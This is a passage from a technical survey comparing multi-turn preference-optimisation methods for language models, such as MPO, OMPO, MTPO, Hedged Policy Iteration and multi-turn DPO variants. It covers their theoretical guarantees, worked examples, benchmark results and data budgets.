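The frequencies must be consistent with one another. In the tutoring example, the tutor asks a question in half the lessons, and students respond by showing their work 80% of the time, so 40% of lessons must reach that state. If the tutor then corrects the faulty step in 30% of all lessons and writes out the solution in the other 10%, we can recover the policy by division. In that state, the tutor corrects the step $0.3/0.4 = 75\%$ of the time.

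Standard algorithms for Markov games let both players observe a shared state, but here neither model sees the other's conversation. Visit frequencies also solve this problem. Each player's frequencies describe only its own conversation, so the resulting policy depends only on that player's transcript. As in SPO, the game is symmetric, so one learner is enough.

Its guarantee also covers an average, which OMPO takes over visit frequencies and then converts into a single policy. If every frequency under the starting policy is at least $d_{\min}$, the average has an exploitability of at most $\epsilon$ after

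$$\frac{10\,H \log(1/d_{\min})}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

updates. Suppose conversations have five turns, every reply has a probability of at least 0.001 and every user message at least 0.1. The rarest conversation then has a probability of $10^{-19}$. For an error of 0.1 per turn, so $\epsilon = 0.5$, MPO's bound is about 276,000 updates. OMPO's is about 6,200 with KL as the divergence and the largest step size the theorem allows. For an error one tenth as large, the numbers are 28 million and 62,000.

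### Is this faster than MTPO?

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* states that OMPO needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ updates, against $1/\epsilon^2$ for earlier methods, including MTPO. MTPO's own theorem measures error differently, as the KL divergence from the equilibrium. Its bound shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, so reaching a divergence of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ updates. But to guarantee through Pinsker's inequality that win rates are within $\epsilon$ of those at equilibrium, the divergence must fall to $2\epsilon^2$, which takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates.

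This conversion is pessimistic if the goal is the equilibrium of MTPO's own penalized game. Near that equilibrium, small changes to the policy barely affect how much the best opponent can gain, so the gain shrinks in proportion to the divergence rather than to its square root, as in Pinsker's inequality. In the game with A, B and C and $\alpha = 0.1$, the divergence falls from 0.033 at MTPO's fifth policy to 0.006 at its tenth, and the best opponent's gain, with penalties included, falls from 0.013 to 0.002. By this measure, MTPO also needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ updates once it is near the equilibrium, though with very large constants.

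MTPO does worse if the goal is the equilibrium without a penalty. A fixed $\alpha$ leaves some exploitability however long training lasts, so $\alpha$ has to shrink along with $\epsilon$. Because the theorem's constant contains $1/\alpha^2$, the number of updates then grows like $1/\epsilon^4$.

| Method | Verdicts | Policy covered | Goal | Order of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | End only | Average | Game without penalty | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
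| MPO | Every turn | Average | Game without penalty | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| OMPO | Every turn | Average | Game without penalty | $1/\epsilon$ |
| MTPO | End only | Latest | Penalized game, error in win rates | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| MTPO | End only | Latest | Penalized game, best opponent's gain | $1/\epsilon$ near equilibrium |
| MTPO | End only | Latest | Game without penalty | $1/\epsilon^4$ |

OMPO therefore approaches the original equilibrium faster in theory, but MTPO's guarantee applies to a model that one could deploy. All the rates are measured in number of updates and assume exact values.

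### Results in gridworlds and dialogue

The preprint first compares MPO and OMPO on ten random gridworlds, which are artificial problems with up to 100 states and two to ten actions. These are small enough to calculate every value exactly. OMPO reached very low exploitability after about 100 updates, while MPO needed about 2,000. This supports the theory under the conditions it assumes.

For dialogue, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on MT-Bench-101, a benchmark of conversations that covers 13 skills. PairRM, a small pretrained preference model, provided the preference judgments, and GPT-4o mini scored each turn of the resulting conversations from 1 to 10. Before this training, the model averaged 6.22.

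| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 6.36 | 6.33 | 5.39 |
| SPPO | 6.48 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| Step-DPO | 6.43 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
| MPO | 6.63 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| OMPO | same as MPO | 6.74 | 6.78 |

Iterative DPO and SPPO sampled five complete conversations from each opening and learned from comparisons between them. Step-DPO, MPO and OMPO instead sampled several replies to the same transcript at each turn. At their best, MPO and OMPO scored 0.16 and 0.20 points more than SPPO. OMPO's lead over MPO was only 0.04 points, and the scores have no error bars, so the experiment doesn't show that the optimistic step helps a language model.

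GPT-4o mini's scoring also favors methods that learn from each turn. It rated every turn and averaged the ratings, so a reply that looked weak got a low rating for its own turn even if it improved the rest of the conversation. Shani and colleagues judged finished lessons, and the methods trained on whole conversations did better there. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but in each, the scoring matched the kind of feedback that the proposed method uses.

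The gains were also uneven across the 13 skills. Step-DPO's best score for asking for clarification was 6.39, compared with 6.19 for OMPO. For keeping a conversation going by asking questions, its best score was 6.26, compared with OMPO's 5.95. On mathematical reasoning, OMPO finished at 4.31, below the starting model's 4.46.

### What the practical version leaves out

The algorithm in the dialogue experiment differs from the one in the theorems. To save computation, it uses only the verdict on the current turn instead of the sum of all remaining verdicts. It also compares replies to the same transcript, so the opponent no longer starts from the beginning of the dialogue. The policy then learns by regression, with a fixed normalizing constant as in SPPO. For OMPO, the researchers also compare the best and worst new replies with five from the previous policy to get the earlier win rates for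 the extrapolation.

With these changes, a reply gets no credit for what happens later. In the tutoring example, the policy would learn to explain immediately, no matter how well the questioning strategy worked. The conversations still come from the current policy, but each turn gets the kind of feedback that Shani and colleagues used for their single-turn baselines.

The preprint includes a test of this shortcut. When MPO estimated Q-values from the whole remaining conversation, its win rate against the starting model was slightly higher than with the shortcut in the first two rounds and about the same after the third. The researchers concluded that the current turn is enough. That may be true for this benchmark, but the test could reveal a large difference only if early replies often changed the rest of the conversation.

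### Reasoning steps in place of turns

The same framework covers mathematical reasoning by treating each step of a solution as a turn, with no user between turns. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 10,800 problems and used a preference model based on Llama 3 for the preference judgments.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85.6% | 55.4% |
| Step-DPO, GPT-4 locates the first error | 86.8% | 58.4% |
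| Step-DPO, same preference model as MPO | 87.5% | 56.2% |
| MPO | 87.3% | 57.9% |
| OMPO | 87.8% | 57.9% |

The differences between trained models on GSM8K are too small to distinguish from sampling noise, since each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points on the 1,319 test problems. On the harder MATH problems, MPO and OMPO improved on the starting model by about 2.5 points and nearly matched the version of Step-DPO that used GPT-4. They did this without the correct answers or a model that could find the faulty step. The result supports step-by-step comparisons more for reasoning, where a wrong step usually stays wrong, than for dialogue.

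### An interaction with no last turn

MPO and OMPO, like MTPO, need to know the number of turns in advance. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that people rarely end a conversation after a fixed number of turns and that the model may not know when the end is coming. Their alternative, the Markov decision contest, lets the interaction run forever and compares typical moments from it. A moment is a state together with the reply the model gives there, and its long-run frequency under a policy is

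$$d^\pi(x,y) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{h=1}^{N} \Pr_\pi(x_h = x,\; y_h = y).$$

A preference margin $M$ states how strongly the rater prefers one moment to another. If the preference comes as a probability, the margin is that probability minus 1/2. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if its average margin is never negative:

$$\sum_{x,y}\sum_{x',y'} d^\pi(x,y)\, d^{\pi'}(x',y')\, M\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

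Suppose one assistant is helpful 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, and raters prefer a helpful moment to an unhelpful one in 90% of comparisons, a margin of 0.4 over an even split. The first assistant has the better moment in $0.6 \times 0.5 = 30\%$ of random pairings and the worse one in $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$. Its average margin is $0.4 \times (0.3 - 0.2) = 0.04$, so it wins 54% of comparisons.

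Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the margin is a difference between two rewards, but margins can also form cycles.

### Why memory doesn't help

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a policy has no advantage from using the entire history of the interaction, for example by acting differently after every hundredth turn. The payoff depends only on a policy's long-run frequencies, and a policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce any frequencies that a history-dependent policy achieves. In state $x$, it gives reply $y$ with probability $d(x,y)/\sum_{y'} d(x,y')$, the same division that converts OMPO's frequencies into a policy.

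The policy may still have to randomize if preferences form a cycle, whereas with a fixed reward some deterministic policy is always optimal.

The theorem requires the process to be unichain. This means that, under any deterministic policy, the interaction eventually settles into the same set of recurring states, whichever state it starts from. Otherwise the long-run frequencies could depend on how the interaction happened to begin.

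### A small linear program

The equilibrium of a finite game is the solution to a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The textbook version lists every deterministic policy as a separate option, so ten states with five possible replies in each give $5^{10}$ options, or nearly 10 million.

Colaço Carr and colleagues use the frequencies as the variables instead. The frequencies must be nonnegative and sum to 1, and the interaction must enter each state as often as it leaves it. For any fixed frequencies, finding the opponent's best response is also a linear program. Its dual, an equivalent problem with one variable per constraint, is a maximization, so it can be combined with the choice of frequencies into a single linear program. This program has $|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{Y}| + |\mathcal{X}| + 1$ variables and $2|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{Y}| + |\mathcal{X}|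 + 1$ constraints. In the example, that is 61 variables and 111 constraints.

Computers can therefore solve a contest exactly in time polynomial in the numbers of states and replies, just as they can solve an ordinary decision process. This is surprising because a contest allows more general preferences. But the program has a variable for every state and reply, so it is no use for text, where both numbers are enormous.

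### Hedged Policy Iteration

For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI). It first gives each moment a score, the average margin by which that moment beats a random moment from the current policy:

$$c_\pi(x,y) = \sum_{x',y'} d^\pi(x',y')\, M\big((x,y),(x',y')\big).$$

The Q-value of a reply is the expected sum of these scores over the whole future. This infinite sum stays finite because a policy ties with itself on average, which makes the long-run average score zero. Once the state of the interaction no longer depends on where it started, further turns add nothing on average. The process must also be aperiodic, meaning that it doesn't move through its states in a fixed rotation, because then its state would always depend on the starting point.

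HPI then multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{\eta Q(x,y)}$ and rescales, as MPO does. The latest policy may not converge, so HPI averages the frequencies over all $K$ iterations and returns the policy that produces the average. The best opponent's margin against this policy is at most

$$4\,M_{\max}\,\tau\,\sqrt{\frac{\log |\mathcal{Y}|}{K}},$$

where $M_{\max}$ is the largest margin and $\tau$ depends on how slowly the interaction forgets its starting point. With ten replies, $M_{\max} = 0.5$ and $\tau = 10$, it takes about 370,000 iterations to bring the bound down to 0.05. If $\tau$ were 100, it would take 37 million. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but a larger problem may take longer to forget and so have a larger $\tau$.

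The deep-learning version collects moments from the current policy and scores each one by its average margin against the others. A standard method estimates the Q-values from these scores. By default, the deep-learning version returns the latest policy, although the theorem covers the average policy. A variant, HPI-Clip, limits each policy change as PPO does.

### Thirteen tasks in simulated control

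Colaço Carr and colleagues compared both versions of HPI with SPO on 13 simulated robot tasks of up to 2,048 steps per episode. They trained each method ten times per task and measured the area under its learning curve, which is larger when a method learns quickly and performs well by the end. In 11 standard tasks, the margin was the difference between two rewards. HPI-Clip did clearly better than SPO on 7 of these and clearly worse on 1, and HPI did better on 6 and worse on 1.

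The other two tasks had cyclic preferences. In one, a tall walking posture beats a fast one, a fast one beats a stable one, and a stable one beats a tall one. The optimal policy spends a third of its time on each. In the other, the rater prefers an arm that reaches outward and is further ahead counterclockwise, so the best policy traces a circle. Both versions of HPI did clearly better than SPO on these tasks. They kept most of their overall advantage when every method used a preference model trained on 100,000 comparisons instead of the true preferences.

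Much of that advantage comes from more detailed feedback. HPI gets a score for every step, while SPO gets one result per episode and divides it equally among the steps. Averaging the scores over more steps made performance worse in most of the tasks. The comparison therefore shows the value of judging each step when such judgments are reliable, but none of the tasks involved language. Colaço Carr and colleagues left out MTPO and OMPO, saying that both solve a penalized game, although OMPO's original payoff has no penalty.

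### Do the assumptions fit dialogue?

A contest needs a finite set of states to which the interaction can return. If the state is the full transcript, it grows with every message, so no state occurs twice and every long-run frequency is zero. One could instead define the state as the most recent part of the transcript that fits in the model's context window. But users remember what they said earlier, so the window alone doesn't determine how they will respond. The theorem about memoryless policies would then not apply, and a model that kept notes on earlier messages might do better.

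If every user eventually leaves for good, every policy spends nearly all of an infinite future in the state where nobody is there, so all policies tie. The usual solution is to start a new conversation whenever one ends. This makes the states recur, but it also weights each conversation by its length. Suppose all conversations last two turns, and half are pleasant and half frustrating. An assistant that stretched the pleasant ones to eight turns would raise its share of pleasant moments from 50% to 80%. If raters prefer pleasant moments to frustrating ones 90% of the time, it would beat the original assistant in 62% of comparisons without having helped anyone more.

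An interaction without a fixed end more naturally describes an assistant that works with the same person for months, but the unichain condition is harder to meet in that setting. If a user decides after the first exchange whether to trust the assistant and never reconsiders, the same policy can lead to either of two permanent situations, and its long-run frequencies depend on which one occurs.

The comparisons would also be hard to make. A contest pairs random moments from two interactions, so a rater might have to choose between a reply about a tax form and a reply about a poem. MTPO and OMPO compare conversations that start from the same opening, so the rater can judge both against the same request.

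## What offline multi-turn DPO assumes and what it can guarantee

In theory, MTPO, REFUEL and OMPO score a reply by its average result over the ways a user might respond. Offline multi-turn DPO has only the response the user gave in each stored conversation, so its derivation requires users to respond predictably. It also requires raters' preferences to follow a Bradley-Terry model and the dataset to cover whatever the trained policy will do.

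### Accounting for the user's luck

Xiong and colleagues show why predictability matters by solving for the optimal policy one turn at a time, from the last turn back to the first. Let $V^*(x_h)$ be the penalized score that the optimal policy expects from state $x_h$ onward, with $V^*(x_{H+1}) = r(x_{H+1})$ at the end. The value of a reply is an average over the user's possible responses:

$$Q^*(x_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(x_{h+1}) \mid x_h, y_h\big].$$

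MTPO's Q-function also subtracts the current turn's penalty, but that penalty is the same for every reply. At each state, the policy then faces the single-reply problem that DPO solves, with $Q^*$ in place of the score. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y_h \mid x_h) = \mu(y_h \mid x_h)\, e^{(Q^*(x_h,y_h) - V^*(x_h))/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \log\frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid x_h)}{\mu(y_h \mid x_h)} = Q^*(x_h,y_h) - V^*(x_h).$$

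The user's luck at turn $h$ is the difference between the value of the state that actually followed and the value expected beforehand, $L_h = V^*(x_{h+1}) - Q^*(x_h,y_h)$. It is positive when the user responds better than average. Replacing $Q^*$ with $V^*(x_{h+1}) - L_h$ and adding up the turns cancels the intermediate values:

$$\alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid x_h)}{\mu(y_h \mid x_h)} = r(x_{H+1}) - V^*(x_1) - \sum_{h=1}^{H} L_h.$$

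The two conversations in a training pair share an opening, so $V^*(x_1)$ drops out of their difference. The luck in users' replies generally doesn't cancel, but the multi-turn DPO loss leaves it out. This is correct if users are predictable or if the variation in their replies never affects the value.

The tutoring example uses the same scores as for REFUEL (1 for understanding, 0.5 for copying, 0 for giving up). The reference policy is the original tutor, and $\alpha = 0.5$.

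| Lesson | Score | Value of opening | Luck | $\alpha$ × sum of log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor asks, then corrects the step; student understands | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Tutor asks; student gives up | 0 | 0.67 | −0.73 | 0.06 |
| Tutor explains; student understands | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| Tutor explains; student copies | 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

A rater has a 73% chance of preferring the lesson in which the explanation worked to the one in which the student gave up. But the optimal tutor asks more often and explains less often than the reference policy. When the rater makes the likelier choice, DPO trains the policy in the wrong direction on this pair, and only other pairs can correct the error.

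Xiong and colleagues also bound the omitted term. With probability at least 0.9, the total luck is at most four times the square root of the sum of its variances at each turn. If luck has a standard deviation of 0.2 at each of ten turns, the total has a standard deviation of 0.63 and the bound is 2.5. The typical error therefore grows with the square root of the number of turns.

### Why more data doesn't remove the bias

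Luck averages to zero after any given reply, so one might expect it to cancel in a large dataset. Suppose reply A leads to a conversation with score 10 for 30% of users and score 0 for the rest, while reply B always leads to a score of 2. A has the higher average, 3. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins only

$$0.3\,\sigma(8) + 0.7\,\sigma(-2) \approx 38\%$$

of its comparisons with B. If the reference policy gives each reply half the time and $\alpha = 1$, the optimal policy gives A 73% of the time, while the DPO loss is lowest for a policy that gives it 38% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct figure is over 99.99%, and DPO's is under 1%.

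The luck after A is either +7 or −3 and averages to zero, but the bias remains because raters record only which conversation won, not by how much. A's good ending beats B by 8 points and wins 99.97% of comparisons, but a 2-point lead would already win 88%.

The bias is much smaller when scores differ less. If all the scores in this example were a tenth as large, A would win 52% of comparisons, and DPO would infer a difference of 0.088, close to the true difference of 0.1. The sigmoid is almost a straight line for small gaps, so the effects of lucky and unlucky user responses nearly cancel. Random user responses therefore bias DPO most when they change the outcome so much that raters almost always agree.

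As with the risky reply in the section on the preference game, methods that maximize the average score, such as REFUEL and multi-turn RLHF, would favor A, while MTPO would favor B. Favoring B is the intended result for MTPO, but DPO's stated target is the average score.

Xiong and colleagues suggest a correction for dialogue. A value network would estimate the luck in each conversation, and the loss would subtract the difference in luck from the predicted score gap. In the example, A scores 8 points more than B when it ends well, with luck of +7, and 2 points less than B when its luck is −3. Subtracting the luck gives the correct difference of 1 in both cases. However, DPO would need a critic again, which Xiong and colleagues acknowledge makes it less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning, and they leave the method to future research.

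### Derivations that treat the user as part of the policy

A shorter derivation of multi-turn DPO hides the problem. It treats the whole conversation as one reply, applies the single-reply formula to its probability, and cancels the factors for the user's turns from the resulting ratio. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) derives a loss this way for models that plan and use tools.

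The formula multiplies the probability of each trajectory by $e^{r/\alpha}$, including the parts that the model doesn't write. In the example with A and B and $\alpha = 1$, 99.9% of conversations would have to contain A and end with a score of 10. No policy can achieve this, because 70% of users respond badly to A. The derivation is sound for a calculator or code interpreter that always returns the same output for the same input, which is the case Xiong and colleagues designed their loss for.

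DMPO, the loss of Shi and colleagues, has a related difficulty. It gives each turn a reward and applies the KL penalty to visit frequencies $d^\pi(x,y)$, which count turn $h$ with weight $\gamma^{h-1}$. The formal solution is

$$d^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^\mu(x,y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha},$$

with one constant $Z$ for all states. Because a state contains the whole transcript, the ratio of its frequencies under two policies depends on all the replies that led to it:

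$$\log\frac{d^\pi(x_h,y_h)}{d^\mu(x_h,y_h)} = \sum_{k=1}^{h} \log\frac{\pi(y_k \mid x_k)}{\mu(y_k \mid x_k)}.$$

Adding up the discounted rewards therefore counts reply $k$ at its own turn and at every later one. After normalization, this gives the DMPO weight stated in the first section:

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^H}\sum_{h=k}^{H}\gamma^{h-1} = \frac{\gamma^{k-1}(1-\gamma^{H-k+1})}{1-\gamma^H}.$$

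Early replies count more because they affect the chance of reaching every later state.

But a policy can't choose visit frequencies freely because they must be consistent with how users respond, as in OMPO. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the formal solution may be unattainable. They state that, in general, no loss can rigorously optimize the objective in changing multi-turn environments, and they present DMPO as a good approximation.

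In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) raise two further objections to DMPO. They argue that it applies the discount twice, once in the visit frequencies and once in the sum of rewards, and they find no rigorous justification for its length normalization. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the sum for a two-turn conversation contains the constant $\alpha \log Z$ 1.9 times and the sum for a three-turn conversation contains it 2.71 times, so the constants don't cancel when the two are compared. DMPO divides each sum by its own factor, 1.9 or 2.71. This removes the constant, but DMPO must then assume that raters judge a weighted average of the turns instead of their total.

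*LiteCoder-Terminal* nevertheless prefers DMPO because standard DPO treats a multi-turn interaction as a single step and ignores changes in the environment. This matters more for dialogue than for the command line, where the same command in the same situation usually produces the same output. When the output is predictable and a rater scores the final result, the equally weighted loss of Xiong and colleagues is already exact.

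### Starting again from the mistake

Ma and colleagues change the data as well as the loss. They note that when two conversations start from the opening, the better one may score higher because the other speaker behaved differently. In their method, segment-level DPO, GPT-4o finds the turn where the model went wrong in an unsuccessful conversation. The model then generates five continuations from just before that turn. GPT-4o picks the part of the best continuation that raised the score, and training compares it with a segment of equal length from the original conversation.

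The shared history removes chance differences before the mistake, and equal lengths make the constants cancel without normalization. However, the published loss doesn't follow directly from visit frequencies. Substituting them into a three-turn segment counts the first reply three times, the second twice and the third once, while the published loss counts each reply once.

Luck after the mistake still affects the outcome, and picking the best of five continuations can increase its effect. A reply that works for only 10% of users has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If the method keeps the success and discards the failures, the training pair makes the reply look better than it is.

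Ma and colleagues tested these methods on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two characters negotiate, compete or cooperate while pursuing private goals. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B model that had already been trained to imitate conversations by GPT-4-turbo. The table shows the trained model's scores, from 0 to 10, for achieving its goals when talking to a copy of itself and to GPT-4o.

| Training after imitation | With itself | With GPT-4o |
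|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| DPO on whole conversations, equal weights | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| DMPO on whole conversations | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| Segment-level DPO | 8.56 | 8.13 |

Equal weights and DMPO's weights gave almost the same results on the same data, so the choice of weights, though disputed in theory, made no practical difference here. Training on whole conversations helped even though the other speaker was unpredictable, which shows that a biased loss can still be useful. Segment-level DPO did best, but the results come from a single test run, and GPT-4o found the mistakes and selected the segments for its training pairs. No baseline was an online method such as MTPO.

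DMPO's weights made slightly more difference in Shi and colleagues' tests on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks. When the rejected trajectories contained repeated actions or meaningless words, DMPO earned a higher average reward than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO's performance fell quickly as these trajectories got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly stable. Early turns were probably more informative in this dataset because much of the noise came later.

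### What comparisons reveal about scores

Even with predictable users, DPO needs a rule that converts choices into scores. Such scores require preferences that have no cycles and are what Zeng and colleagues call complete, meaning that a rater can compare any two options. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes a particular distribution for the rater's random errors.

The exact form of these errors matters when outcomes are random. Wang and colleagues prove that if the function linking score gaps to choices is unknown, comparisons may not determine the optimal policy, even with only two candidates. In the example, Bradley-Terry raters prefer a conversation with score 10 to one with score 2 in 99.97% of comparisons, and one with score 2 to one with score 0 in 88%. A steeper function could produce the same choices with scores of 4.5, 2 and 0. A's average score would then be 1.35, making B the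 better reply. More comparisons of the same conversations could not settle which function is right.

The same difficulty arises when raters make no errors. If they always choose the conversation with the higher score, A wins 30% of comparisons whether its good ending is worth 3 or 10. Its average score is 0.9 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the choices don't show whether A is better than B.

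These results apply to any method that learns scores from comparisons, including multi-turn RLHF and REFUEL with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Collecting new conversations doesn't correct a wrong link function. The preference game avoids this problem because a win rate has the same meaning under every link function, although it ignores the size of score gaps.

### Coverage and later turns

Wang and colleagues note that theoretical work on offline learning from score-based preferences assumes a dataset with good coverage. A short derivation shows what this means for multi-turn DPO. Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy, whose log-ratios imply a score for every conversation,

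$$\hat r(\tau) = \alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{\hat\pi(y_h \mid x_h)}{\mu(y_h \mid x_h)}.$$

Let $\epsilon$ be the average squared error in the difference between two implied scores, measured over independently drawn pairs of stored conversations with the same opening. For any policy $\pi$, let $C(\pi)$ be the largest ratio between a conversation's probability under $\pi$ and its probability in the data. If $J_\alpha$ is the average score minus the KL penalty, then for any other policy $\pi^\dagger$,

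$$J_\alpha(\pi^\dagger) - J_\alpha(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{C(\pi^\dagger)\, C(\hat\pi)\, \epsilon}.$$

The trained policy is optimal for its own implied scores, so if $\pi^\dagger$ does better on the true scores, the difference must come from errors in the implied scores on conversations that one of the two policies produces. The average squared error on these conversations is at most $C(\pi^\dagger)C(\hat\pi)$ times the average squared error on the stored pairs.

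The data must therefore cover both a good policy and the policy that training produces. That second policy is unknown in advance, so a guarantee made before training needs data that covers every policy DPO might return. If users are unpredictable, $\epsilon$ can't reach zero in general, because part of the score depends on randomness in their replies that the log-ratios cannot represent.

As in REFUEL's theorem, later turns weaken the bound because the ratios for successive replies multiply. Suppose a good policy always gives one particular reply at each turn, and the policy that collected the data gave that reply 20% of the time. Of 10,000 stored conversations, about 2,000 contain the good first reply, about 400 contain the first two, and only about 3 contain all five. $C(\pi^\dagger)$ is 5 for one turn and 3,125 for five. If the trained policy behaves the same way, keeping the bound below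 0.05 requires an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 for one turn but about $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$ for five.

A network may do better than this calculation suggests by generalizing from similar transcripts. The KL penalty also helps. If users are predictable and the data come from $\mu$, the optimal penalized policy makes no conversation more than $e^{R/\alpha}$ times as likely as $\mu$ does, where $R$ is the range of the scores. With $R = 1$, this limit is 7.4 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 22,000 for $\alpha = 0.1$, regardless of the conversation's length. The trained policy may exceed the limit, because the DPO loss doesn't directly control replies that never appear in the data.

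Gao and colleagues trained three versions of DPO on the last reply only and measured each version's win rate against the starting model. Their results suggest how much fresh data helps at different turns.

| Source of the training data | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored transcripts and stored last replies | 51.2% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| Stored transcripts and new last replies | 56.2% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 51.6% |
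| New transcripts and new last replies | 56.8% | 53.0% | 52.4% | 53.7% |

New replies produced most of the overall improvement. New transcripts added almost nothing at the first turn but 3.6 points at the fifth, as one would expect if stored histories become less relevant in later turns. With 500 test conversations, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

Online training still needs coverage, which REFUEL's theorem also requires. Because methods of this kind don't explore strategically, Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best possible policy. Their advantage is that they measure errors on conversations generated with the current policy, so REFUEL's theorem has no equivalent of the term $C(\hat\pi)$ for the policy's own drift away from a fixed dataset.

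### Guarantees of five methods

Iterative DPO lies between offline DPO and REFUEL because it collects new preference pairs between rounds. In the scheme of Xiong and colleagues, one policy exploits the data collected so far while a second explores. In practice, the second may be an earlier version of the model or use a different sampling temperature. Their theoretical algorithm also estimates how the environment responds, so it can handle random and unknown transitions. The practical algorithm uses the multi-turn DPO loss and lacks that ability.

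The choice of reference policy also changes the target. If $\mu$ stays fixed, every round aims for the same penalized optimum. If each round instead uses the previous policy as its reference, and the score is fixed and transitions are predictable, the exact solution after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\mu\, e^{t r/\alpha}$. Five rounds with $\alpha = 1$ are then equivalent to one round with $\alpha = 0.2$, and the effective penalty shrinks toward zero as rounds continue. In the mathematics experiments, the moving reference did better on problems like those in training, but Xiong and colleagues note that a stronger penalty better preserves other skills.

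| Method | Target | Preferences | Transitions | Coverage | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Best penalized score | Bradley-Terry | Predictable | Data must cover a good policy and the trained one | Score gap limited by coverage and fitting error |
| Iterative DPO | Best score, with or without penalty | Bradley-Terry | Predictable for the DPO loss, random for the theoretical version | A second policy explores | Regret over all rounds, theoretical version only |
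| REFUEL | Score of any covered policy | Fixed reward | Random | Every current policy must cover the comparison policy | At least one policy is good; gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus error |
| MTPO | Equilibrium of the penalized game | Any preference model | Random | Exact values in every state | Latest policy; KL of order $1/t$ |
| OMPO | Equilibrium of the game with a verdict at every turn | Any preference model | Random | Exact values and positive starting frequencies | Average policy; exploitability of order $1/T$ |

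The guarantees are hard to rank because they rest on different assumptions. Shani and colleagues allow users to respond randomly and preferences to be cyclic, but their theorem for MTPO avoids the coverage problem by updating every state with exact values. The DPO and REFUEL bounds allow fitting errors. In an ideal problem where users respond predictably and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, offline DPO with perfect coverage reaches its target in a single optimization, without needing a sequence of policies to converge.

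### The case for training offline

Offline DPO needs no reward model or new samples, and its loss is stable. Truong and colleagues describe it as more stable than methods that learn from a reward at the end of a long trajectory, some of which also need a value model that can introduce errors. This is mainly an argument for the loss rather than for offline training, since their own method still generates new trajectories from the current policy and compares the best with the worst.

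Offline methods have also scored higher than reinforcement learning on some tasks. With a Llama-2-7B model and cleaned data, Shi and colleagues report an average reward of 0.701 for DMPO and 0.642 for PPO in the shopping environment. On familiar science tasks, DMPO scored 0.724 and PPO 0.594. The PPO results come from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. DMPO also used expert trajectories as its preferred examples, which gave it good coverage of successful behavior.

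Stored conversations with real users can also avoid errors that a simulator introduces. MTPO's and REFUEL's guarantees allow for random responses, but those responses usually come from a simulator during training. In the example with A and B, suppose simulated users respond well to A only 15% of the time instead of 30%. A's average score in the simulator is then 1.5, so REFUEL would choose B, although real users would give A an average of 3. A reward model fitted to stored conversations with real users, together with the average score after each reply, could correctly identify A as better without a simulator.

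Offline DPO is therefore most suitable when conversations are short, the data include many good and bad replies at every turn, and users' responses have a modest effect on the final score. A strong penalty also makes it easier for the data to cover the target policy. Customer-service conversations that follow a few common paths might meet these conditions, but open-ended tutoring over many turns probably would not.

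## How many conversations and judgments each approach needs

Training on preferences requires policy updates, sampled conversations and preference labels, each counted separately. A policy update changes the model's parameters once. A sampled conversation requires a real or simulated user to answer the model at every turn. A preference label is one judgment comparing two conversations. The convergence theorems for MTPO and OMPO cover only the number of updates, because they assume that the algorithm already has the exact value of every Q-value.

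Estimating those values from samples would take many conversations. A win or loss has a standard deviation of up to 0.5, so estimating the win rate after one reply with a standard error of 0.01 can take 2,500 conversations. With two turns, ten possible replies and ten possible user messages, there are 10 first replies and 1,000 combinations of state and reply at the second turn. Estimating all of them would take about 2.5 million conversations, and the next update would need new estimates. OMPO's faster rate reduces the number of updates but not the number of conversations each one needs. Practical algorithms use far fewer conversations because a neural network generalizes between similar transcripts.

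### A worked budget

Suppose conversations have ten turns and an online run makes 1,000 updates, each with 64 new pairs. The run produces 64,000 pairs, or 128,000 conversations, in which the user writes 1.28 million messages. An offline dataset of 20,000 pairs contains 40,000 conversations and needs 20,000 labels. At the same batch size, one pass through the dataset takes 313 updates.

| | Offline DPO | Online, raters judge every pair | Online, trained judge |
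|---|---|---|---|
| Policy updates | 313 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conversations | 40,000 | 128,000 | 168,000 |
| User messages | 400,000 | 1.28 million | 1.68 million |
| Labels from raters | 20,000 | 64,000 | 20,000 |
| Verdicts from a preference model | 0 | 0 | 64,000 |

The last column describes MTPO as Shani and colleagues implemented it, assuming that the judge learns from the same 20,000 pairs as offline DPO.

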